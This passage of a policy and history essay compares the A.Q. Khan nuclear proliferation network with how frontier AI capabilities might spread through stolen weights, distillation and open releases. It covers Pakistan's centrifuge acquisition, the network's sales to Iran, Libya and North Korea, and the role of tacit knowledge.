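# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of frontier AI models: would one secret success spread faster than a first bomb?

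## The comparison and the terms it needs

Secondary proliferation happens when someone who was not the first developer of a dangerous capability passes it on. The best-known case is the Khan network, a group of Pakistani officials, foreign engineers, traders and workshops. The metallurgist A.Q. Khan used it to buy uranium enrichment technology for Pakistan's atomic bomb and then to sell that technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the word "proliferation". *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses it for AI capabilities that spread where regulators can hardly see them, for instance through small models, hidden models and models that anyone can download.

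Both subjects raise the question of how soon others obtain a decisive capability after one party secretly obtains it. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) dates the first American nuclear test to 1945, the Soviet to 1949, the British to 1952, the French to 1960, the Chinese to 1964 and the Indian to 1974. The American bomb stopped being a secret in August 1945, so these dates show how fast a success spread once the world knew of it. A hidden success might spread more slowly, since rivals would not know there was anything to copy.

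The usual vocabulary for onward spread, the movement of a capability from one holder to the next, comes from *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004), which appeared within a year of the Khan network's exposure. The paper distinguishes three problems. In latent proliferation, a country obeys, or appears to obey, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while it develops what a weapons programme would need. In first-tier proliferation, a state without nuclear weapons builds an illegal programme with the help of technology or material bought or stolen from the established nuclear exporters. In second-tier proliferation, developing states trade with one another, each supplying what another lacks, and the paper calls the resulting networks "proliferation rings". Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant to Pakistan in 1975, which was first-tier proliferation, and his later sales were second-tier.

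Braun and Chyba argue that a ring reinforces itself, because each transfer makes the next programme cheaper and faster and leaves outsiders less time to react. Export controls work by restraining the established suppliers, so they lose their effect once the buyers can manufacture for one another. Braun and Chyba expected that rings, left unchecked, would eventually make the controls moot. They relied on open sources, many of them press reports that cited unnamed officials, so some of their account of who sold what was provisional even at the time.

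Secondary proliferation is slightly broader than Braun and Chyba's second tier. They sort suppliers by whether the supplier's country belongs to the formal groups of nuclear exporters. No such groups exist for AI models, so the useful test is whether the supplier developed the capability first.

### Enrichment, and why the material is the hard part

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning a gaseous uranium compound at high speed in a cylinder. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. One machine changes the mixture only slightly,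 so engineers link many of them in a series of stages called a cascade, and each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

A rough count shows that most of the effort in enriching uranium for weapons comes before it reaches 4% uranium-235, about the level of ordinary reactor fuel. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235 and 993 heavier ones. To reach 4%, a plant must remove some 825 of the heavier atoms. To reach 90%, it must then remove nearly all of the remaining 168. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the waste. A country that can make reactor fuel has therefore mastered most of what weapons material requires, which is why latent proliferation worries inspectors.

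The unit for this effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. By the figures Braun and Chyba cite, Pakistan's first centrifuge model, the P-1, produced 2 to 3 SWU a year, and its successor, the P-2, produced about twice as much. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium takes about 200 SWU. A weapon that needs 15 kilograms therefore takes about 3,000 SWU, or a year's work by 1,000 to 1,500 P-1 machines. The Hiroshima bomb, a cruder design, contained about 60 kilograms, which would take about four times as many machines to produce in a year. A state with a better design needs less material, but it always needs some.

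Making fissile material takes a large plant and thousands of precisely made parts, most of which a new programme has to buy abroad. Outsiders can notice the purchases and buildings, and sometimes stop them, whereas a design fits in an envelope. MacKenzie describes control over fissile material as the most prominent barrier to proliferation up to the mid-1990s. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb, also expected the material to be the harder part. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the weapon would be too easy. Design was still easier than making the material, but it proved much harder than the physicists had expected. Los Alamos ended up with a staff of several thousand, many of them working on engineering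 tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what Wigner left out was skill. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and send it. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it through practice and from one another, as a child learns to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They contend that if all design work stopped and the last designers died without successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon, however many documents survived.

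They drew on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, and the record of how other countries got the bomb. That record bears most directly on onward spread, because two countries set out to copy an existing American design. The Soviet team had Stalin's full backing and a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

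Britain started with more, since over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory that was meant to spare the country from repeating the Americans' work. In 1944, planners imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. By then, the intended copy of the American bomb had taken five years and become a different design.

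Missing skill does not explain all of that delay. Both countries were also building an industry to produce plutonium, and Britain's weapons team had to compete with other parts of the state for staff. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing in the mid-1990s, admit that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in its first two tests despite having access to Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately chosen not to copy. Some of the designers who stressed the need for judgement were also arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress it. The physics of a basic weapon is also fairly forgiving, unlike that of a modern warhead close to its limits. A cautious conclusion is that missing skill slows a copyist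 and raises the cost, but it did not stop any of the states that persisted.

All of this evidence is about designing and making weapons, but Khan sold mainly centrifuges. Whether buyers of centrifuges run into the same trouble is a separate question, and Iran and Libya had very different results.

### What there is to copy in AI

A current AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

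Training is the process that produces the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists its inputs as data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. In this report, "training methods" means the algorithms, recipes and engineering knowledge that a developer needs to produce a model, as distinct from the model itself. Some of this is written down in code and internal documents, but some is presumably tacit, since researchers learn by trial which experiments to run and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong.

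Training a model and running it have very different costs, and confusing the two would distort the comparison with the bomb. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for running the model, which engineers call inference, every time someone uses it. One training run takes far more compute than one use of the model, yet Sastry and colleagues reported that inference took up most of the world's AI compute, because so many people use the systems. Someone who obtains the weights doesn't have to pay for training, but the number of copies they can run still depends on how many chips they own. A state that wanted a stolen model to do the work of thousands of engineers would need a great many chips.

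The cost of running a model with any fixed level of ability has fallen fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024 for systems as good as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That level was well behind the frontier by the end of the period, so the figure shows how much cheaper older capabilities became for latecomers, not what the newest ones cost.

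It is also easy to understate training costs by leaving out earlier research and trial runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.576 million on compute to train its V3 model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post with almost the same title as the 2026 paper, points out that this figure excludes such work, and it cites an outside estimate of about $1.3 billion for the company's total infrastructure. The two sums measure different things, since the infrastructure serves many projects, but the gap suggests why training methods are worth stealing. A party that knows which methods work can skip much of the search for them.

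Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. A developer collects the outputs of a stronger model, the "teacher", and trains a "student" model to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 such examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so this few examples can be enough only if the student is already fairly good. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, and it helps only developers who can obtain the teacher's outputs.

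In an open release, the developer itself publishes the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, a full account of the architecture, enough code to run the model on any input, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that such a release usually omits the full training code and the datasets. The recipient gets a working model and can adapt it, including by removing its safety restrictions, but does not learn from the release how to make the next one.

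### A covert AI success, and the objects to compare

A covert AI success happens when a party builds a model that an agreement forbids or limits, and no other party knows. Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One signatory gathers chips in an undeclared data centre, trains a model with ten times the permitted amount, and finds that it works. If no other party knows at that point, the state has succeeded covertly. Discovery a month later might still keep the model from reaching anyone else, but it would come too late to prevent the success.

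The example is imaginary, but its number comes from an American executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that size and did not forbid them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A limit on operations is also an imperfect substitute for a limit on capability. As Sastry and colleagues note, better algorithms and chips lower the cost of reaching any given level of capability, so a fixed cap would restrict capability less over time, and a state might eventually reach a dangerous capability without exceeding it.

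Sastry and colleagues also liken a single AI chip processing data to a single centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Adding the knowledge and the people gives four pairs.

| Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Role in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb material (highly enriched uranium) | Model weights | The product that holds most of the cost and effort |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | The machines that make the product, needed in large numbers |
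| Centrifuge and weapon drawings | Training methods, so far as someone has written them down | Explicit knowledge of how to make it |
| Skilled engineers and machinists | Researchers and engineers | Tacit knowledge of how to make it work |

The pairing is a hypothesis to test against the cases. Its first row is the most doubtful, because anyone who holds a file of weights can copy it at almost no cost, while every kilogram of enriched uranium has to be produced in a centrifuge cascade.

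## How Pakistan acquired centrifuges and began to sell them

### The theft from URENCO

URENCO is a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. In May 1972 FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did development work for the consortium's Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges. Khan came from Bhopal in India, moved to Pakistan at sixteen, and later studied metallurgy in the Netherlands and Belgium. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. His employers let him enter although he had no clearance, and he went back many times.

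According to Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, Khan later said he returned to Pakistan because of India's defeat of Pakistan in 1971 and its nuclear test in May 1974. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help build a nuclear bomb. Late that year URENCO's Dutch partner asked him to translate German documents on two more advanced centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had the documents to himself for 16 days.

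Pakistan began buying centrifuge equipment before Khan came home. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. FDO took Khan off enrichment work in October, as the Dutch authorities grew more suspicious of him. On 15 December he left abruptly for Pakistan. Laufer writes that he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of parts and materials. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. He won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons, and the prosecutors did not renew the charges.

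Clary (2004), in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*, suggests that the list of companies may have mattered more than the designs. This is plausible because the companies already had the tacit knowledge that drawings lack, so Pakistan could buy parts from them and put off learning to make its own.

### From drawings to weapons-grade uranium

Khan first worked for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), quarrelled with it, and in July 1976 persuaded Bhutto to give him sole control of uranium enrichment. He founded his own laboratory on 31 July and built its enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Its engineers adapted the G-1 into the P-1 and first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, only twenty months after the laboratory opened. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, renamed the laboratory after Khan in 1981, and most writers call it KRL, for Khan Research Laboratories.

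They could move that fast because they bought so much. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, judge that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Khan agreed, and spoke proudly of a country that "could not make sewing needles" taking on one of the most difficult technologies there was. He bought everything he could on the open market, and recalled that European firms had begged him to take their equipment.

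European governments tightened their export controls in the late 1970s. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, explains that Pakistan's agents then stopped asking for whole units and bought individual components, unfinished pieces that the rules did not always cover, and machines to make parts in Pakistan. They paid up to 50% above the market price and often sent two or three buyers after the same item so that at least one would get it. Some of this trade was legal. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with the export controls in force at the time.

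Keeping the machines running was harder. Khan's engineers took shortcuts and had few instruments for finding faults, and their centrifuges broke down. Clary cites a Western intelligence official who said that within five years the breakdowns had devastated the first cascades, and Pakistan had to spend heavily to replace them. So people copying centrifuges had some of the trouble that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in weapons design, even though Khan had worked in the original industry and could buy from the original suppliers. It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from missing skill, because Clary blames haste.

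It is uncertain when Kahuta first made weapons-grade uranium. Khan later claimed it was 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Pollack reports his claim that the plant was producing enough for weapons by early 1983. Laufer and Clary say Pakistan first had enough for one weapon in the mid-1980s. Both accounts could be right, since a plant can produce weapons-grade uranium for some time before it has enough for a bomb, but Khan also had an interest in claiming an early date. Pakistan therefore took seven to ten years to get from stolen drawings to the material for a bomb.

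Pakistan also needed a weapon to put the material in, and China reportedly helped. Laufer writes that in the early 1980s Khan acquired the blueprints of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. The best evidence emerged two decades later, when Libya gave up weapon documents that it had received from the Khan network. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), by Albright and Hinderstein, reports that they included dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers made fun of Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of PAEC, which suggests that they worked for his rival at Kahuta. Nothing in the papers directly proved that they came from Pakistan. If the usual reading is right, though, China provided teachers as well as drawings, and so passed on some tacit knowledge. It also means that Khan went on to sell a European centrifuge and a Chinese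 warhead, neither of which Pakistan had developed.

Pakistan tested its weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India carried out a new series of tests. PAEC, not Khan's laboratory, had developed the first generation of these weapons. The tests came more than a decade after Pakistan had the material, and the delay was at least partly political. In 1987 an Indian journalist goaded Khan into saying that Pakistan had already turned its enriched uranium into a weapon, which the government was keeping quiet to protect its relations with Washington. Khan's boast proves little by itself, but measuring the speed of copying by the date of the first test, as histories of the bomb usually do, could put Pakistan's success ten years too late.

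### How the buying network became a selling one

Khan could sell what he had because almost nobody in Pakistan could check on him. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter in the 2007 study *Nuclear Black Markets* by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), describes how this came about. Zia feared foreign spies, so he ordered more secrecy and divided the programme into sealed compartments. PAEC answered to the government, but KRL did not, and only the president could question what Khan imported or exported. The security staff at Kahuta reported to Khan, and their job was to keep spies out. Clary adds that the military officers posted there were close to retirement and hoped for jobs afterwards, so they had little reason to annoy him. Secret supplies for the war in Afghanistan crossed Pakistan throughout the 1980s, and nuclear goods could travel under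 the same cover.

By the middle of that decade Khan also had stock to sell. KRL had begun work on the P-2, a centrifuge derived from the German G-2. Its rotor, the part that spins, was made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, instead of the aluminium used in the P-1. The change to the P-2 left Kahuta with unwanted P-1 centrifuges and parts. Laufer reports that Khan also began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. A foreign supplier or intelligence service that noticed such an order would naturally assume it was another Pakistani purchase.

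Some of the excess may have come from corruption. According to Pollack, Pakistani investigators later suspected Khan of demanding kickbacks from suppliers and of buying more than he needed to skim money from the payments. On that view, he accumulated a surplus first and began exporting later. Yet the surplus cannot be the whole explanation for the exports, because Khan was looking for customers very early. Pollack dates Khan's first known offer to January 1984, when he explained to Libyan officials what a weapons programme required and proposed to sell it to them. They declined because the technology looked too difficult. The first sale that the IISS study could document was to Iran in 1987.

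Khan could make these sales through the people who had bought for him, so he did not have to recruit a new organisation. In Dubai he relied on S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born trader whose SMB Group had sold him computers, and on Farouq's Sri Lankan nephew, B.S.A. Tahir. By 1987 both were marketing P-1 components, and Tahir later took over the company and became Khan's most important associate. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had worked for Leybold-Heraeus, which made vacuum and gas-handling equipment, and Khan was one of its best customers. Gerhard Wisser, a German living in South Africa, had supplied Kahuta with pumps in the 1980s. According to the IISS study, many of the Europeans and South Africans stayed on when Khan turned to exports because the work was the same and the pay was much better.

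Fitzpatrick, who edited the study, counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who dealt with Khan and describes them as loosely connected, with no chain of command. Some also did legitimate business. Some arranged deals on their own initiative, which makes it hard to say where Khan's network ended.

The trade depended on Dubai, where goods could pass through the free-trade zone with few controls. Workshops shipped parts there under false end-user certificates, documents that state who will finally use the goods, and traders repacked the parts and sent them to the real customer. The workshops often did not know who that was.

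For the first ten years or so, the network mainly passed on Pakistani surplus and equipment bought from established suppliers. That stopped being enough in the late 1990s, when Libya wanted an entire plant with 10,000 new P-2 machines. Each had about 100 different parts, so the order came to roughly a million components. David Albright, a physicist who investigated the network, told Pollack that Kahuta's workshops could not have made so many without someone noticing. Khan and Tahir therefore spread the manufacturing across several countries. The IISS study and Albright and Hinderstein describe a division of labour along these lines:

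| Place | Main participants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan and colleagues at KRL | Designs, surplus and sample machines, technical authority |
| Dubai | Farouq, Tahir and trading firms | Orders, money, storage, repacking and onward shipment |
| Europe | Engineers, brokers and equipment makers | Machine tools, materials, subcomponents and advice |
| South Africa | Wisser and Johan Meyer's firm TradeFin | Equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and draw it off |
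| Turkey | Two electrical workshops | Motors and the devices that control their speed |
| Malaysia | SCOPE, a new precision-engineering plant | Aluminium centrifuge parts |

The arrangement depended on places with good enough workshops and weak enough controls. Albright and Hinderstein observe that the network looked for countries with capable industry but little knowledge of nuclear technology, where neither the firm nor the customs office would recognise a centrifuge part. SCOPE's representatives said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, and the IISS study reports that officials of its parent company were cleared of knowing the real purpose. The work was also split up so that most workshops saw only a fraction of the machine, and SCOPE made 14 of the roughly 100 types of part.

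Tahir had money and a full set of drawings, but his first attempt to make components in Dubai stalled because he could not find enough trained workers. He had to move production to a place that already had machinists.

By this stage the network was selling far more than spare centrifuges, and it offered Libya a complete plant, the uranium gas to run through it, a machine shop to make more centrifuges, training, and documents for a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein call this "one-stop shopping". Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, compared it to Walmart. Fitzpatrick rejects that comparison because, as far as anyone knows, the network sold only centrifuge technology and, at least once, a weapon design.

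President Pervez Musharraf's government removed Khan from KRL in March 2001. Khan moved his operations to Dubai, and most of the Libyan business took place after that. A decade earlier the network had needed leftover equipment from Kahuta, but now its members could work from complete sets of P-1 and P-2 drawings on computer disks, along with instructions for assembly and testing. Albright and Hinderstein consider these designs and manuals the key to the network's success, and warned that copies could become the core of a new network after the old one had gone. Drawings are easy to copy and hide, so arresting the people who had used them would not necessarily recover them.

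### Why they sold

Khan's most obvious motive was money. A dossier on him by Pakistan's anti-corruption bureau listed several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Pollack thinks Khan wanted the money mainly for the admiration it could buy. He paid for schools, welfare projects and public buildings, many of which bore his name, and his website listed 63 gold medals. Albright and Hinderstein add two other motives, pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology. Resentment fits all his known sales, while pan-Islamic feeling fits those to Iran and Libya but not those to North Korea.

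Khan may also have believed that some of his customers would fail. In a 2004 statement to the Pakistani authorities, he wrote that he had never seriously thought the Iranians and Libyans could master the technology, because they lacked the infrastructure and trained people. The claim helped his defence, but Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist at Princeton, gave it some support when he told Pollack that Khan knowingly sold junk: incomplete or rejected drawings, and used or broken parts. A buyer who relied on Khan for the missing knowledge might also keep paying him.

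Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, discusses the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with several of the network's foreign suppliers and concludes that most were well-off men moved by greed. Griffin, who denies any wrongdoing, told Coll that the world would be safer if everyone had "a big stick" than if only a couple of people did. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly helped supply Libya, said he was three years from retirement and expected to lose his job and part of his pension if he reported his employer. The network depended on people who found it easier not to ask questions.

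### Who was responsible

On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television and read a statement in English taking sole responsibility for the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest. The government said that he had acted alone and that the state had not known.

Khan had told a different story two months earlier, in a letter meant for his wife. He wrote that one top general had asked him to send centrifuge drawings and components to Iran, and that another had accepted a $3 million bribe from North Korea through him and then ordered him to send machines to North Korea. When Musharraf's power weakened, Khan began to say that a military agency had written his confession. Later he blamed the foreign members of the network for all the sales. Pollack remarks that Khan has made nearly every possible claim about who was responsible, so none of them deserves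 much trust without other evidence.

Other evidence is scarce, partly because Pakistan controlled access to Khan, the main witness. Albright and Hinderstein report that the government passed on information and let the IAEA send Khan written questions, but let no outsider interview him. By 2006 the government had detained many Pakistanis but prosecuted none.

Clary's 2004 essay sets out the case on each side. It is hard to believe that no one in authority noticed the sales, which lasted some fifteen years. Some of the goods apparently travelled on military aircraft, and Khan was conspicuously rich. He bought a hotel in West Africa and named it after his wife. But it is also hard to see what Pakistan gained. Estimates of Libya's payments ran from $50 million to $100 million, a small sum for such a risk when Saudi Arabia had reportedly paid China $3 billion for a few dozen missiles. General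 Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran, but the dealings with Iran seem to have begun before his term and continued after it.

In that essay Clary found the evidence inconclusive. A year later, his master's thesis for the American Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005), argued that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Clary found no proof that the state knew about the transfers, and that he thought the risks to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small for the state to have taken part.

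This argument is weaker than it looks because it treats Pakistan as a single decision-maker weighing advantages and disadvantages. The IISS study describes how the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power and undermined one another between Zia's death in 1988 and Musharraf's coup in 1999. A general could have approved a sale for his own reasons, even if it made no sense for the country. The lack of proof also counts for less because the government has kept investigators away from the people who might supply it.

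Fitzpatrick and the IISS study assess state involvement sale by sale. At one extreme, the state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for Kahuta. At the other, the Libyan deal was almost entirely private. Pakistan had no strategic reason to help Libya, and Khan was out of office for most of the deal. Iran lies somewhere between. Zia reportedly told his officials to "play around" with Iranian requests and yield nothing of substance, while many people suspect Beg of at least knowing about later dealings, which he denies. No one has produced an order to Khan to supply Iran. State involvement is most plausible for North Korea, because the centrifuges went to a government from which Pakistan was officially buying missiles. Albright, as summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), similarly judged that the transfers to North Korea had some higher-level support, while those to Libya and most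 of those to Iran did not.

The sale-by-sale account fits the evidence best, though the state shares the blame even where Khan acted without permission. Successive governments gave him access to aircraft, exempted his cargo from inspection and let him vouch for his own closest deputies. They acted against him only late and gently. The Arms Control Association dates the first Pakistani inquiry into nuclear transfers to 2000. That year intelligence officers searched a plane that Khan had chartered to North Korea and found nothing. According to the IISS study, someone had apparently warned him. Musharraf later admitted that he had retired Khan in 2001 to stop him passing on more secrets, but nobody then stopped the business in Dubai.

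Clary's thesis argues that a government in a hurry for a weapon frees its scientists from ordinary rules and later finds it hard to reimpose them, especially on a man the public regards as a hero. This holds whichever account of Khan is true. The secrecy that hid Kahuta's work from foreign governments also hid Khan's activities from Pakistani officials. A state may fully intend to keep a new covert capability to itself and still set up the programme in a way that lets an insider sell it.

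### Refused offers and the fourth customer

Iraq is the best-documented case of an offer that did not lead to a sale. In 1995 United Nations inspectors searched a farm owned by Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, and found an Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990, two months after the invasion of Kuwait. The memo described a meeting with an intermediary who said he represented Khan. The intermediary offered designs for a nuclear weapon, help with enrichment, and materials from western Europe through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The IISS study gives the price as $5 million in advance plus a 10% commission on purchases, while Pollack gives $150 million for a bomb in about three years. The smaller figure may have been a down payment on the larger.

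Iraq's weapons scientists feared a trap, since Pakistan was an American ally, but they advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample. The Gulf War began three months later, so Iraq did not exactly refuse the offer. Khan and the Pakistani government denied that there had been one. Laufer describes the IAEA's inquiry into the memo's authenticity as inconclusive, but according to the IISS study, the agency's officials were convinced that the offer was real and that Iraq had not asked for it.

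There is much less evidence about Syria and Egypt. Khan reportedly visited Syria several times in the 1990s, and President Bashar al-Assad says that he rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001. Pakistani investigators reportedly concluded that Khan's middlemen had offered Syria help but had not supplied any. Albright and Hinderstein write that Egypt is believed to have turned down an offer, but they do not say what it included. Lerch's associates also approached South Africa in the late 1980s, but it already had its own centrifuge programme. These refusals, like Libya's in 1984, show that a sale required not only a willing seller but also a government that wanted a bomb, trusted the salesman, and believed that its own people could make the equipment work.

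The IAEA suspected that the network had another customer. Its inspectors traced nearly all the components from Tahir's operation, but some records described shipments that they never found in Libya, Dubai, Malaysia or anywhere between. Olli Heinonen, who led the investigation, told Pollack that members of the network used to speak of "the fourth customer", meaning one besides Iran, Libya and North Korea. Most speculation centred on the Middle East. Inspectors took an interest in a large building at Hasakah in Syria because it resembled the plans for Libya's enrichment plant, but it proved to be a cotton-spinning factory.

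Pollack, writing in *Playboy*, proposed India, the enemy against which Khan had built Pakistan's bomb. He pointed out that only three countries are known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's. Two of them, Iran and North Korea, were Khan's customers, and India is the third. In 2006 Albright's institute revealed that the Indian government had advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts. The advertisements and documents given to bidders indicated a design very close to the G-2. The two programmes also shared a supplier. A South African court document states that Wisser had sold specialised equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s, around the time that India began experimenting with faster machines. Khan gave his interrogators two conflicting explanations of how Pakistani technology might have reached India. In one, his foreign suppliers had served both countries without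 telling either. In the other, an Indian connection inside Farouq's company had exploited him. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that there was a "strong probability" that India's programme had roots in the Dubai network.

This evidence makes a link between India and some of Khan's suppliers quite likely, but it is much weaker evidence that Khan sold to India. A resemblance to the G-2 does not prove that the design came through Pakistan, since the G-2 was a European machine and someone else could have leaked it. Wisser had his own reasons to sell and, according to Pollack, was offering centrifuge designs to South Africa at about the same time. Musharraf had reason to prefer a story in which foreigners in Dubai betrayed Pakistan. Nothing in Pollack's account connects India to the missing shipments, which Heinonen said the network might have destroyed, dumped or kept somewhere.

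If the middlemen did supply India without Khan's knowledge, they stole centrifuge technology from him as he had stolen it from URENCO, and Pakistan's technology helped the country Pakistan least wanted to have it.

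## Iran: two decades from bought designs to working enrichment

Iran wanted centrifuges before it met anyone from the Khan network. The 1979 revolution left about $10 billion of nuclear contracts with Western firms unfulfilled, and by Iran's account, most of its later attempts to buy reactors and fuel plants elsewhere failed. Its officials began searching the technical literature on centrifuges in 1985, and around the same time they decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market.

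Most of what outsiders know about the purchases comes from IAEA inspectors, who reconstructed them after 2003 from Iranian documents and interviews with Iranian officials and network members. The fullest early account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The agency added to it in November 2005, in a report with the same title, and in November 2007, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions*. Iran changed its story several times, so the record is most reliable where network members confirmed what the Iranians said.

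### What Iran bought

On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology and asked for complete confidentiality. The prime minister approved five days later. That year Iranian representatives met Farouq, Khan's partner in Dubai, who gave them a list of European companies that made suitable equipment, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014).

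A handwritten page records what the network offered: a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, workshop equipment, and the means to turn enriched uranium back into metal and cast it. Two thousand P-1 centrifuges could have made enough material for one or two weapons a year. Iran told the inspectors that it took only drawings, specifications and some parts of one or two centrifuges, and that it bought other items on the list directly from other suppliers.

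The 1987 papers included 15 pages on converting uranium gas to metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres, which are components of nuclear weapons. Iran said the network had supplied these pages without being asked. That is possible, since the network tended to sell everything together, but Iran would have had reason to say so even if it had asked for them. By 2007 the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had tried the process.

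Iran says it had no further contact with the network until 1993, when the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer. The IAEA could not confirm who had approached whom. Between 1994 and 1996 Iran received parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and what was apparently a duplicate set of the P-1 drawings. Inspectors concluded that Libya had ordered most of these goods and that the network had delivered them to Iran instead. The price is uncertain, but according to the Acronym Institute, Malaysian police who investigated the network spoke of "millions of dollars" worth of components.

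The parts were poor. Iran and members of the network agree that the network handed over the P-2 drawings as compensation at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. In 1997 the network had to replace faulty bellows, the flexible joints in a centrifuge's rotor, and Iranian officials held a series of meetings with the middlemen to complain about quality and ask technical questions. Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium on imported components, some of it enriched to about 70%. Iran said the parts had arrived contaminated, and in 2004 the IAEA thought the evidence, on balance, supported this for much of the contamination. Iran's account also fits Kemp's remark to Pollack that Khan sold used parts and junk.

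### Slow tests, exposure and suspension

Iran began testing centrifuges at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre in 1988. By its own account, only three researchers worked on the project until 1993, and few people joined them before 1997. In 1995 Iran moved the work to the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. The staff struggled to make components and to build machines that ran reliably. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, who later headed the Atomic Energy Organization, recalled that early centrifuges kept breaking down until a study found that technicians had left microbes on the parts as they handled them. The tiny extra weight unbalanced the rotor enough to reduce the machine "to powder". The French educational site La Radioactivité quotes the story in *Technical Challenges*. It illustrates tacit knowledge, since an experienced assembler would probably have worn gloves without thinking about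 it.

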